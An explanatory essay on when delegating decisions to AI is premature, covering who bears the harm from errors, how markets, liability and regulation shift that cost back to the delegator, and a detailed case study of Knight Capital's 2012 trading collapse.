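# Premature Delegation to AI: When Markets Correct It and When Others Bear the Harm

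## What is premature delegation, and who can end up paying for it?

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions without a person approving each one. A bank delegates when its software grants or refuses small loans on its own, and so does a laboratory that lets a model choose and launch experiments overnight. The delegator is the firm, agency or laboratory that hands over the decision. Delegation is premature when, given the system's current reliability, the total expected harm to everyone affected exceeds the expected benefit.

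The test for premature delegation applies at the time of the handover, because whoever delegates to AI usually has to commit before knowing which problems will turn up. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) includes this uncertainty in its formal account of when delegating is rational. So one disaster or one lucky year does not prove whether a delegation was premature. And a handover that is reckless with this year's model may be sensible with next year's.

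A firm's profit from delegating can overstate the benefit to society, because part of it may be a business-stealing gain, meaning profit won from rivals. The rivals lose what the firm gains, so this part is only a transfer. Human decision-makers also err, or are too expensive for many people to consult, so *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) compares delegation with a baseline and considers who is better or worse off.

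In an invented example, a bank receives 10,000 applications a year for small-business credit and saves $40 on each, or $400,000, by letting an AI system decide. In 1% of cases, or 100 a year, the system makes an error that a loan officer would have avoided. Each error does $6,000 of damage, of which the bank bears $1,000 and other people bear $5,000. The total harm of $600,000 exceeds the savings, so the delegation is premature, yet the bank bears only $100,000 of the harm and comes out $300,000 ahead. The bank's $1,000 per error is internalized harm, the part of an error's cost that the delegator pays. The other $5,000 is externalized harm, the part that falls on anyone else and that the delegator does not repay. If the error rate halves, total harm drops to $300,000 and the delegation is no longer premature, although the people harmed by the remaining 50 errors are no better off.

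### Advising and deciding

When an AI system only advises, a person still decides whether to act on its output. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide the process further, into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the bank's case, the software might estimate a 9% chance of default, recommend refusing the application, refuse it, or go on to close the applicant's existing credit line.

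Darapaneni and colleagues compare two versions of a customer-service agent built on the same model, one that can only draft refunds and one that can issue them up to a limit. In their formula, expected harm is the product of the probability of failure, the value at risk, the system's authority to change things without a human, and the number of further steps before someone catches the failure. The formula is conceptual and they have not fitted it to data, but it implies that a firm can cut expected harm by narrowing the system's authority, without making the model more accurate.

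In practice, the line between advice and decision blurs. Tony Bader's *The autonomy paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) describes a recruiter with an AI-made shortlist and a credit officer with a risk score. Each approves the final decision, but the system has already ranked the options and settled which ones deserve attention. If the credit officer has only forty seconds per file, the system is formally giving advice, but the errors that get through will look much like those of a system that decides alone. Managers seem to notice the confusion. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports a survey of large companies by the research firm Vanson Bourne, in which 37% said AI had made it less clear who owns a decision.

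Firms have already delegated considerable authority, though some have delegated far more than others. Most of it goes to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as databases, e-mail or payment software. The accounting firm EY (2026) and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% said their organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. In the past year, 99% had seen at least one agent problem or near miss, of unknown severity. British financial firms are more cautious. About 100 firms completed the survey behind the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026); 80% of respondents had deployed agents and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy,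 according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英国央行调查* (2026). In PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesaler and 90% of retailers let agents look up information but not execute anything. All of these findings rely on managers' own accounts of what their software is allowed to do.

### Who pays for one error

An externality is a harm or benefit that an activity causes for people outside it. For example, a courier might save two minutes by double-parking but delay thirty other drivers by two minutes each. Those drivers lose an hour in total, but the courier bears none of that loss, so double-parking looks efficient to the courier.

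In one of the bank's 100 errors, the system mistakes a deferred tax bill for an unpaid one and cancels a healthy bakery's overdraft.

The bank, as delegator, loses the interest it would have earned, some staff time and perhaps the account, and its shareholders bear that loss. The losses from some automated systems' errors fall mainly on the firm that uses them and its shareholders. In 2012, for example, an error by Knight Capital's trading software, which was conventional rule-based code and not AI, cost the firm more than $460 million.

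The bakery is the bank's customer. It cannot pay for flour, shuts for two weeks and loses its regulars. A customer has some leverage because it can complain or move to another bank, but only if it finds out what went wrong. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that someone an AI system has misjudged may never learn why. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports a warning from Britain's financial regulator that the banks' race to adopt AI that acts for itself brings new risks for retail customers.

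The harm also reaches the bakery's two employees, who miss a fortnight's wages, and the café that buys its bread. They are third parties, meaning people harmed who are neither the delegator nor its customers, investors or suppliers. They can't take their business away from the bank because they have none with it, and they often have no other recourse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined a collection of material on AI agents in which 30 items showed clear effects on third parties. Those people rarely got notice of what the agent had done or a way to challenge it. The paper observes that the person who gives an agent permission is often not the person who needs a remedy.

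Other banks may make the same error. Suppose five banks in the region license the same model from the same vendor. All five cancel overdrafts for firms with deferred taxes in the same week, flour merchants start demanding cash, and sound businesses fail because their neighbors have failed. This is market-wide harm, which arises from many firms' delegations together, and nobody can attribute it to any one of them. A shared supplier is a realistic assumption, since third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important in the Bank of England survey, as 凤凰网 also reported.

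Society at large bears harms that are harder to see. Taxpayers support the people out of work. More slowly, the bank's loan officers stop practicing the judgment that would have caught the mistake, and nobody trains new ones. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical model of AI adoption, treats a population's ability to check AI output as a public good, something everyone benefits from whether or not they helped to maintain it. A firm that replaces skilled staff with AI considers its own loss of skill but ignores the loss to everyone else. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

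### What can send the cost back

Three forces can return a cost to the delegator: markets, liability and regulation.

Market self-correction is the process by which losses, lost customers, falling share prices or business failure make firms withdraw or repair a bad delegation without anyone ordering them to. This may already be happening. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among companies that deploy autonomous agents, the share that let them make some changes to live software with no human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Perhaps such changes had harmed those companies, but a drop that large in one month could also come from a different set of respondents.

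Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm caused to others. It applies after the harm has occurred, and it works only if a victim is willing to claim and can prove the cause, and the defendant has the money to pay. A firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause is called judgment-proof, and losses beyond those assets do not deter it. Regulation can apply beforehand, by requiring tests or human sign-off or by forbidding a use. It doesn't need a victim to come forward, but the regulator must know what to require.

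The argument to be tested is that competition, the first of these forces, corrects premature delegation only to the extent that the delegator bears the harm from its errors. Harm that falls only on others gives the delegator no reason to change its behavior.

An error rate of 5% would cost the bank itself $500,000 a year, more than the system saves it, so the bank would drop the system on its own. At 1%, the bank keeps using it, while other people lose $500,000 a year.

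The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains the nearest thing to an official statement of this worry. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries. In discussing market failures, they write that private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source". They add that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Their example is AI-generated intimate images made without the consent of the people shown, who suffer psychological and social harm that the product's price doesn't reflect.

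Each of those conditions blocks correction differently. When harm is diffuse, no single victim has enough at stake to act; none of the thirty drivers will sue the courier over two minutes. When harm is delayed, the delegator has already booked the savings by the time the harm appears, and the manager who approved the system may have changed jobs. When nobody can trace the harm, neither customers nor courts know whom to punish. The bakery's employees know they lost two weeks' pay, but they can't connect the loss to a misread tax record at a bank.

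Bengio and colleagues do not expect the other forces to fill the gap on their own. They consider it uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, because responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and much of the information a claimant would need is not public. Agents that work with less human oversight add to the uncertainty. Legislation takes years, while the best systems improve from month to month. Competition can even discourage caution, because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less careful rival.

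This argument is based on economic reasoning, and the passage gives no measured estimate of how much AI harm the market leaves uncorrected. The passage is also mainly about the companies that build AI. The same logic applies to a bank or a hospital that deploys someone else's model, but how much it matters there is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a lot by type of decision.

The degree of internalization also varies for the same decision. The bank's $1,000 share of each $6,000 error depends on the account terms and the law. If the terms let the bank withdraw an overdraft at any time without giving a reason, it may owe the bakery nothing. If the law entitles the bakery to compensation for a wrongful refusal, the bank's share might be $4,000, and at a 1% error rate the system would just break even. The employees and the café would still lose money.

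If the AI vendor has agreed by contract to cover the bank's losses, the bank has less reason for caution and the vendor has more. This helps only if the vendor can find and fix the errors. As Darapaneni and colleagues note, such a contract divides the loss between the deployer and the provider but does nothing for the person harmed.

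## What did Knight Capital's collapse show about competition as a discipline?

Knight Capital, a brokerage, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. On August 1, 2012, one of its programs traded out of control for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Within a year Knight had merged with a rival. The case shows what happened to one firm that let a machine make decisions and then had to pay for most of the damage. It can't show how often AI systems err, because the program was conventional software.

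### Forty-five minutes in August 2012

The fullest public account of the collapse is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. An old router function, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anything had switched it on.

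In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) reports that the program offered brokers incentives to complete orders on the exchange, much like the payments Knight and others had used to lure that business away. Knight therefore presumably had a commercial reason to be ready on the first day. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused an old flag, an on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg. The flag would start the new function on servers with the new code, but it would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

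Knight began installing the new code in stages on July 27, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

At about 8:01 on the morning of August 1, an internal system began sending Knight staff automated e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they came in, and nobody acted on them.

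When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling 397 million shares. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the router. As the system kept trading, technicians looked for the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

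Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It was also short about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and now had to buy them. Knight's buying had pushed prices up. According to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012), the losses seem to have come when Knight sold the overpriced shares back into the market for less.

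### What the error cost Knight

The loss exceeded Knight's revenue for the whole previous quarter, which The New York Times put at $289 million. Knight's shares fell 32% on the day of the error and 63% the next day, to $2.58. Those falls imply a price of a little over $10 beforehand. Based on the 98.2 million shares counted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Knight Capital Survives the Weekend, with Exponential Dilution* (2012), Knight's market value fell from about $1 billion on July 31 to about $250 million two days later. That drop exceeded the trading loss by roughly $300 million, so investors evidently expected Knight's owners to lose something more, such as customers or control of the firm.

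Knight's shareholders lost control of the company within days. Over the weekend, a group of financial firms led by the investment bank Jefferies agreed to invest $400 million for preferred stock that they could convert into about 267 million new shares, or $1.50 a share. This left the existing shareholders with a claim on about 27% of the company. A company that sells so much of itself usually needs its shareholders' approval first, but an Associated Press story in the Lincoln Daily News (2012) reports that Knight got an exception by telling the New York Stock Exchange that its survival was at stake.

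Customers were more forgiving. Three online brokers, TD Ameritrade, Scottrade and E*Trade, stopped sending orders to Knight for a time, but E*Trade was back by the following Monday. Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012) found that August volume fell significantly more on Knight's private trading venue than on rival venues. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reports that Knight took a $143 million charge in October for its weaker brand and competitive position. But WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* reports that Knight's electronic execution arm had gained market share over the year, and that the company would have made a small operating profit in the third quarter without the costs of the error.

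Some customers even joined the rescue. The brokerage Stifel had been sending Knight 38% of its market orders in New York-listed securities and TD Ameritrade 9%, according to Financial Planning's *Knight's Shining Armor*, and both invested. Firms that rely on a supplier have a reason to keep it in business, and here they could also buy a stake cheaply.

In July 2013 Knight merged with Getco, another trading firm and one of its rescuers, to form KCG Holdings. That October the SEC fined Knight $12 million, the agency's first penalty under a rule on brokers' access to the market. The fine was less than 3% of Knight's trading loss, and it was a minor punishment compared with that loss and the terms of the rescue.

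### What it cost everyone else

Knight's collapse fits the argument that competition disciplines a delegator that bears its own losses, but some of the harm fell outside the firm. In 75 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight did over half the trading. Shares in the tiny firm Wizzard Software rose from $3.50 to above $14.

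The SEC found that Knight's orders gave some traders worse prices and others better ones. Much of this was a transfer, and most of Knight's own loss must also have gone to the people who traded against it. The $460 million that Knight's shareholders lost therefore does not measure the harm to society. Knight may have lost more than its error cost society as a whole, which is the opposite of the bank in the earlier example.

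The error also raised other investors' trading costs, with no obvious gain to anyone. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam (2021), in *Slow-moving capital and execution costs*, studied a trading error at a high-frequency market maker that matches Knight's. Stocks the firm bought heavily rose by about 4%, those it sold heavily fell by about as much, and all of them became much harder to trade without moving the price. Prices and the gaps between buying and selling quotes recovered in a day, but institutional investors' trading costs stayed significantly higher for more than a week. Linn and Kapadia (2019), in *Option Spreads and the Uncertain Cost of Equity Liquidity*, found that the gap between buying and selling prices for options on the affected stocks widened by as much as a third. Knight's losses went to whoever had taken the other side of its trades, and did not compensate third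 parties such as a fund that paid more to trade the following week.

### A rule decided who paid

Knight bore its trading loss because exchanges let nearly all the trades stand. They could have been more lenient, since an exchange can cancel a trade it considers clearly erroneous. The firm that made the mistake then gets its money back, and the other side loses the bargain.

The rule for canceling erroneous trades in 2012 was two years old. After the flash crash of May 2010, exchanges had canceled trades at prices 60% or more away from earlier ones, a threshold they chose only after the event. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) replaced that discretion with fixed percentages. If an error affected between 5 and 19 stocks, exchanges would cancel trades at prices at least 10% away from a reference price, usually the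 last sale before the error. If it affected 20 or more, the threshold was 30%. Exchanges could no longer make an exception to these thresholds because a trading firm's own system had malfunctioned.

Knight's error was so widespread that the 30% threshold applied, and most of its trades fell far below it. The Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging* reports that the New York Stock Exchange identified irregular trading in 148 stocks and canceled some trades in six. Knight asked the SEC for an exemption over the weekend, and the SEC refused. Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, said on television that "we would have liked to see more flexibility". The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, later explained the decision to an industry meeting. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* quotes her as seeing no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology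 mistakes.

Knight had some reason to expect better treatment. In June 2002 a software fault made its computers sell more than a million of its own shares before the market opened, and the price halved. Nasdaq (2002) canceled every trade made in the stock over about 26 minutes, and did so at Knight's request, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Trading’s Shares Sink on SEC, NASD Probe* reported. The shares ended the day down only 7%. While the SEC was considering the 2010 rule, Knight also urged it to let exchanges reprice erroneous trades in line with the market. Repricing would probably have spared the firm much of its loss in 2012.

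A year after Knight's error, Goldman Sachs made one in the options market and lost far less. On August 20, 2013, a configuration mistake turned some of Goldman's internal indications of interest in options into live orders, all priced at $1. According to the SEC (2015), Goldman sent about 16,000 of these orders to exchanges in less than an hour, and about 1.5 million option contracts traded within minutes of the opening. The exchanges, which had their own rules on erroneous trades, then canceled or repriced many of the trades. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, Goldman could have lost $500 million but lost about $38 million. It also paid a $7 million penalty.

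Goldman thus kept about 8% of its potential loss. If Knight had kept the same share of its $460 million loss, it would have lost about $35 million. That would have hurt, but the owners would probably have kept their company.

Much of what the other side loses when an exchange cancels a trade is a windfall, such as the gain on an option bought at an absurd price, but some of the loss is real. For example, a trading firm might buy call options, which gain value when a stock rises, and sell the stock short to protect itself against a fall. If the exchange then cancels the option trade, the firm still has the short sale and loses money if the stock rises. Several firms had warned the SEC about this in 2010. In Goldman's case, a Wall Street Journal report quoted on the blog of the brokerage Themis Trading said the cancellations were likely to hit "a broad swath of trading firms" on the other side.

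The market's correction of Knight therefore depended on a regulator's decision. Competition ruined Knight's owners because the SEC had approved a strict rule and then refused to make an exception for a firm close to bankruptcy. Under the practice of 2002, or that of the options exchanges in 2013, a similar mistake would have cost the firm much less.

### The check that nobody made

Knight's conduct before August 1 is the part of the case that least supports the argument that competition disciplines firms. Knight stood to lose everything from a runaway router, yet it did not take the simple precaution of having a second technician review the first one's work. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code. The SEC concluded that such a review could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event.

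Suppose the check would have cost $1,000 in a technician's time. It would have been worth making if it lowered the chance of a $460 million loss by more than one in 460,000.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011. After a weekend disaster recovery test, one of its trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the settings of the system involved and added a line to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems could send out erroneous orders too.

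The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already required brokers such as Knight to have controls that would stop erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Its main provisions took effect in July 2011. Knight's staff reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 Joyce signed the annual certificate, believing that it confirmed compliance. So advance regulation also failed here, at least in the form of a general duty that the firm assessed for itself.

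In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), the engineer John Allspaw objects to this reading of the case. He argues that the SEC's job was to list the rules Knight had broken, and that such a list does not explain why Knight's staff acted as they did. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, and no independent body investigates trading accidents as one does plane crashes. A missed check looks obvious once everyone knows which check mattered. Allspaw asks whether readers would think Knight more or less prudent if the same mistake had cost it $1,000.

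He is right that the size of the loss doesn't prove that Knight was reckless. Automated routing had served it for years. Judged by what a firm could know at the time, Knight's mistake was to let a new version of the software trade live before anyone had confirmed that the installation was complete, which is a narrower mistake than deciding to automate. The calculation above is also easier now than it was in July 2012, because nobody at Knight had estimated how much the router could lose. But this weakens the case for market discipline as a form of prevention, since a possible loss can only make a firm careful if somebody there has thought of it. Knight, the delegator, stood to bear nearly all of the harm from this error and still failed to prevent it.

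### Did other firms learn from it?

One firm's collapse could still be useful if it frightened other firms, and Schapiro thought Knight's had. She said in late 2012 that the case had an "outsized impact" and that trading firms were asking what would happen to them in a "Knight-type scenario". Knight appointed a new risk officer, reorganized its risk management and had IBM review its processes.

It is harder to attribute other firms' response to fear of loss alone, because the SEC stepped in almost at once. Within a week of the error it was writing rules to replace its voluntary policies on exchanges' systems, according to Treasury & Risk's *Knight losses spur tighter automated trading rules* (2012). It also sent brokerages two batches of questionnaires about their automated trading. In September, ahead of a meeting the SEC had called on the subject, an Industry Working Group (2012) of exchanges,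 brokers and investors sent it proposals that included kill switches at exchanges to cut off a broker whose trading had gone wrong. BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* reports that Schapiro told the meeting she was worried about "collateral damage to investors" and their confidence in the markets, rather than the failure of a single firm.

The best evidence on ordinary practice comes from the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), which drew on interviews with more than 30 technology vendors, brokers, trading firms and exchange professionals. Every exchange interviewed, and two-thirds of the firms that traded on their own account, had had at least one algorithm run out of control. One firm added checks after its first incident, then had a second because somebody introduced a new bug while fixing the first. Most of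 the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies, because checks take time and a slower order may miss its price.

Competition thus rewarded these firms for leaving out controls that might have prevented a collapse like Knight's. People at every level of the industry told the Chicago researchers that they were looking to regulators to set best practice and monitor compliance. They may have wanted someone else to do the work, but a firm that worries about losing trades to less careful rivals also has good reason to prefer a rule that slows everyone down equally.

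Controls did become common in at least one part of the industry. Markets Media reported that when the US futures regulator later consulted on automated trading, every futures broker that answered an industry survey said it had a kill switch or some other way to stop orders. The survey does not show when the brokers installed these controls, or whether Knight's collapse influenced their decision.

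Goldman's error is the more telling evidence, although it is only one case. Goldman had a year to study Knight's collapse and all the resources it needed to act on the lessons. Yet the SEC found that in August 2013 Goldman's written policies on software changes still lacked several precautions that would probably have prevented the error. Its automatic blocks on excessive order flow worked, but staff repeatedly lifted them that morning, and not all the employees responsible understood when the policy allowed this.

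## When does a firm's own interest stop it from delegating too early?

Knight Capital had never estimated how much its router could lose. For a firm that has made such an estimate, the decision to delegate depends on four numbers: the yearly gain from delegating (b), the yearly chance of a serious error that a person would have avoided (p), the total harm to everyone from such an error (L), and the share of that harm that the firm bears (s). Delegating benefits the firm if b is greater than p × s × L, but it benefits society only if b is greater than p × L, because the harm to others counts too.

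Suppose a payments company could save $10 million a year by letting an AI system change its live software without review. Each year, there is a 2% chance that a bad change brings down the network and does $1 billion of total damage to the company, shops and shoppers. The expected harm is therefore $20 million a year. If the company has to pay for all of it, it won't delegate, because the expected harm exceeds the savings. If it pays for only 30%, its expected cost is $6 million, so it delegates. On average, the company then gains $4 million a year and others lose $14 million, so society loses $10 million a year.

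A company's own interest can stop it from delegating too early even if it bears only part of the harm. It holds back when its share of the harm exceeds b/(p × L), the gain from delegating divided by the expected harm, which here is 50%. A larger gain raises this threshold. If delegating saved $18 million a year, it would still be premature, but the company would hold back only if it bore more than 90% of the harm.

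The share of the harm that a firm pays for also determines how early it delegates. A firm that pays for all of it will delegate once the yearly risk falls below 1%, which is also the right point for society, while one that pays 30% will delegate once the risk falls below 3.3%. A firm that pays a share s tolerates a risk 1/s times as high as it should, whatever the gain and the size of the harm. If better models halve the risk every year, the firm that pays 30% delegates about a year and nine months too early, and one that pays 10% more than three years too early.

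Firms choose both whether to delegate and how carefully to do it. An article in Lawfare describes how a company about to launch an AI agent may skip further spending on safety if it expects liability claims to cost less than the precautions. Suppose the payments company could spend $5 million a year on testing and cut the risk from 2% to 0.4%. Expected harm would fall from $20 million to $4 million, and society would gain $1 million a year from the delegation. A company that pays for all the harm would buy the testing and delegate. A company that pays for 30% of the harm would save only $4.8 million through testing, so it would delegate without testing.

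Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points to regulatory fines and civil damages as factors that increase a firm's share of the harm from delegating too early. That share also rises when customers leave after an error, and falls when the firm has limited assets.

The condition assumes that the firm receives all the benefit of delegating. If shops also gained $15 million a year from faster improvements, the total benefit would be $25 million, and society would be better off if the company delegated. But the company would still refuse if it had to pay for all the harm and received only its own $10 million. So a firm can also delegate too late, and making it pay for harm makes that more likely when much of the benefit goes to others.

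### When caution loses business

So far the payments company has had no rivals. Suppose it would lose $8 million a year in business to rivals if it held back. Delegating is then worth $18 million to the company, the $10 million it saves plus the $8 million in business it keeps. If it pays for all $20 million of the harm, it still refuses to delegate. But if holding back would lose it $12 million, delegating is worth $22 million, and it goes ahead.

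In both cases, the benefit to society is $10 million and the expected harm is $20 million. The $12 million is a business-stealing gain, because the company keeps money that would otherwise go to its rivals. Competition has made the firm delegate prematurely even though it pays for all the harm it causes.

The rivals face the same choice. Suppose there are two such companies, each pays for all the harm from its own errors, and $12 million of business a year moves to whichever one delegates alone. One company's expected result for the year is then:

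| | Rival holds back | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | $0 | –$12 million |
| Company delegates | +$2 million | –$10 million |

Delegating is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both companies delegate and each loses $10 million a year. Both would be better off if neither delegated, but a company that held back alone would lose even more. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma disappears if only $8 million of business is at stake, because a company that delegated alone would then lose $2 million.

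Full compensation wouldn't stop the company from delegating too early in the $12 million case, because it would hold back only if it had to pay more than 110% of the harm. That would take a fine or punitive damages on top of the compensation. A rule that stops both companies at once would be simpler, because neither would lose business to the other.

Business-stealing gains this large may not be limited to unusual cases, though how often they occur is an empirical question. In high-speed trading, the firm whose order arrives first gets the trade, so a tiny speed advantage can win all of the business while adding little for anyone else. The gains should be smaller where customers are slow to switch.

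One argument is that competition often makes products safer. Makers of cars and baby products, for example, advertise safety because buyers will pay for it. On this view, competition erodes safety only when outsiders bear the harm, and an AI system that endangered only its developer and customers wouldn't be much of a problem.

But competitors will also take risks with their own survival. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid, but only the highest bidder gets the prize. The bidding harms no outsider, yet the bidders can together spend much of what the prize is worth. Firms compete harder when a little extra effort does more to improve their chance of winning. Closely matched firms therefore have a strong reason to cut corners, while a firm that is far ahead or too far behind to catch up has little.

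This disagreement is partly about wording, since taking business from a rival also affects someone else, but the two views imply different remedies. Liability for harm to outsiders solves the problem if that harm is all that matters. If lost business matters too, a firm may pay for all the harm it causes outsiders and still delegate too early.

### Does danger discourage its own use?

According to an optimistic argument about unsafe technology in general, a technology's danger limits its use when accidents mostly hurt the people who use it. People would stop flying if it weren't worth the risk, so those who fly are on average better off, even though some planes crash. An unsafe technology can make the world much worse only if most of the harm falls on people who don't use it, as it would if a virus escaped from a laboratory. By the same argument, even this harm should shrink with time, because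 a more dangerous technology attracts fewer users and everyone has some reason to try to make it safer.

Nuclear-armed bombers are a hard case for this argument. During the Cold War, the United States kept some of them in the air in case of a surprise attack, and its officials knowingly accepted a higher risk of accidents. In 1968 one crashed in Greenland, without a nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had declared itself free of nuclear weapons, but it could not make the bombers safer or keep them away. The optimist can answer that the flights did end, and that missiles and submarines replaced them.

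The bombers were enormously valuable to their owner, put much of the risk on other people, and were slow to become safer because so much depended on human judgment. Few commercial uses of AI are that bad on all three counts. But the optimistic argument is about what it takes to make the world much worse, and a firm can delegate too early under much milder conditions. The payments company in the example still delegates too early when it bears 30% of the harm and has no rivals.

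The claim that harm shrinks as engineering improves also depends on someone doing the tedious work, such as the check nobody made at Knight.

### Why the answer varies by sector

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are optimistic about most commercial uses of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that market forces will keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". They leave military AI out of their analysis.

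They don't think markets always work. Races to cut safety have been common in industrial history, and their examples include American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats and mines. They say these races happened because companies could push the costs of poor safety onto others, and because customers and workers found safety hard to judge. They write that the race ends once regulation makes companies bear those costs.

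Their best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously, had the best safety record of the four companies they compare, and leads the market. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its license, and was about to close when they wrote. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax safety culture. Tesla faced lawsuits and investigations, and they left its case open. They believe safety contributed to commercial success here. That is plausible, but four companies are a small sample, and Cruise's outcome, like Knight's, depended partly on an official decision, since a regulator took away its license.

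Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, which many people blame for social harm, and neither markets nor regulators did much about it. One reason for the difference is that a car crash is easy to trace to the car, while researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms do to people. Another is that transport has had a century to develop safety standards. They conclude that some uses of AI will resemble transport and others social media, so regulation should differ by sector.

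This fits the condition well, because harm that nobody can trace has a low s. But their claim that the race ends when companies bear the costs is too strong if bearing the costs means only paying for the harm. With $12 million of business at stake, the payments company races even though it pays for all the harm. Inspections and mandatory standards, also among their remedies, can end the race because they bind every competitor.

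The essay's optimistic conclusion also depends on slow adoption. Its authors had seen no case of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, even where regulation was absent, and said the rate of adoption would be important to watch. Senior leaders in EY's survey said they had already given AI agents authority to make decisions, which is hard to reconcile with very slow adoption, even if some of those decisions are less important than they sound.

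In May 2026 the two published another essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute. It deals with deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, and does not return to the differences between sectors. They argue for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, over restrictions on what AI companies may release. Better-defended hospitals and power grids would reduce L, the damage that an error or attack does, which helps whoever caused it. Better defenses would not raise the share of L that a careless delegator bears, and taxpayers and the hospitals themselves pay for much of them.

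### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

Economists who study accident law attribute part of this variation to who the victim is. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reviews their work and separates accidents that hurt a firm's customers from those that hurt third parties. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in where insurance is useful, but the distinction is standard.

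Customers can make a firm pay for its errors without going to court, by paying less for a service they know is unreliable. Suppose an AI travel agent gets one booking in 1,000 wrong and each mistake costs the customer $500. The expected harm is 50 cents per booking, so a customer who knows the error rate will pay 50 cents less than for a flawless service. Over a million bookings, the firm gives up $500,000 in revenue, which is what its 1,000 errors cost its customers. The firm therefore bears 100% of the cost and has reason to fix the system if it can do so for less than $500,000.

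Trout reports that the legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell use models of this kind to argue that markets can partly or even wholly replace liability for harm to customers. But outsiders can't respond to harm by paying the firm less. If each wrong booking also costs a hotel $200 for an empty room, the travel agent can ignore that loss unless a law or contract makes it pay.

The customer's half of the argument depends heavily on what customers know. If they believe that only one booking in 10,000 goes wrong, they will demand a discount of 5 cents, and the firm's share falls to 10%. In later theoretical work that Trout reviews, a firm's precautions tend to fall further below the efficient level the less customers can see of a product's safety. A firm's reputation can make up for some of this missing information, but it works less well when there are many competitors or their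 products are similar.

Customers may also care less about safety than they should. In the 1950s, Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option and only about 2% of its buyers chose them, so competition gave carmakers little reason to make them standard. Most Americans didn't wear seat belts until decades after the law required carmakers to install them.

When customers are the ones at risk, firms can win business from each other by offering safer products. This happens if the products are close substitutes and buyers can judge safety, and some models predict that firms will then take more precautions than are worthwhile. If products differ a lot, each firm behaves more like a monopolist and spends less on safety. When safety depends on research that a firm must pay for in advance, more competition can reduce safety because each firm has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. The evidence is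 also mixed, with some studies finding that stronger liability does little to improve product safety.

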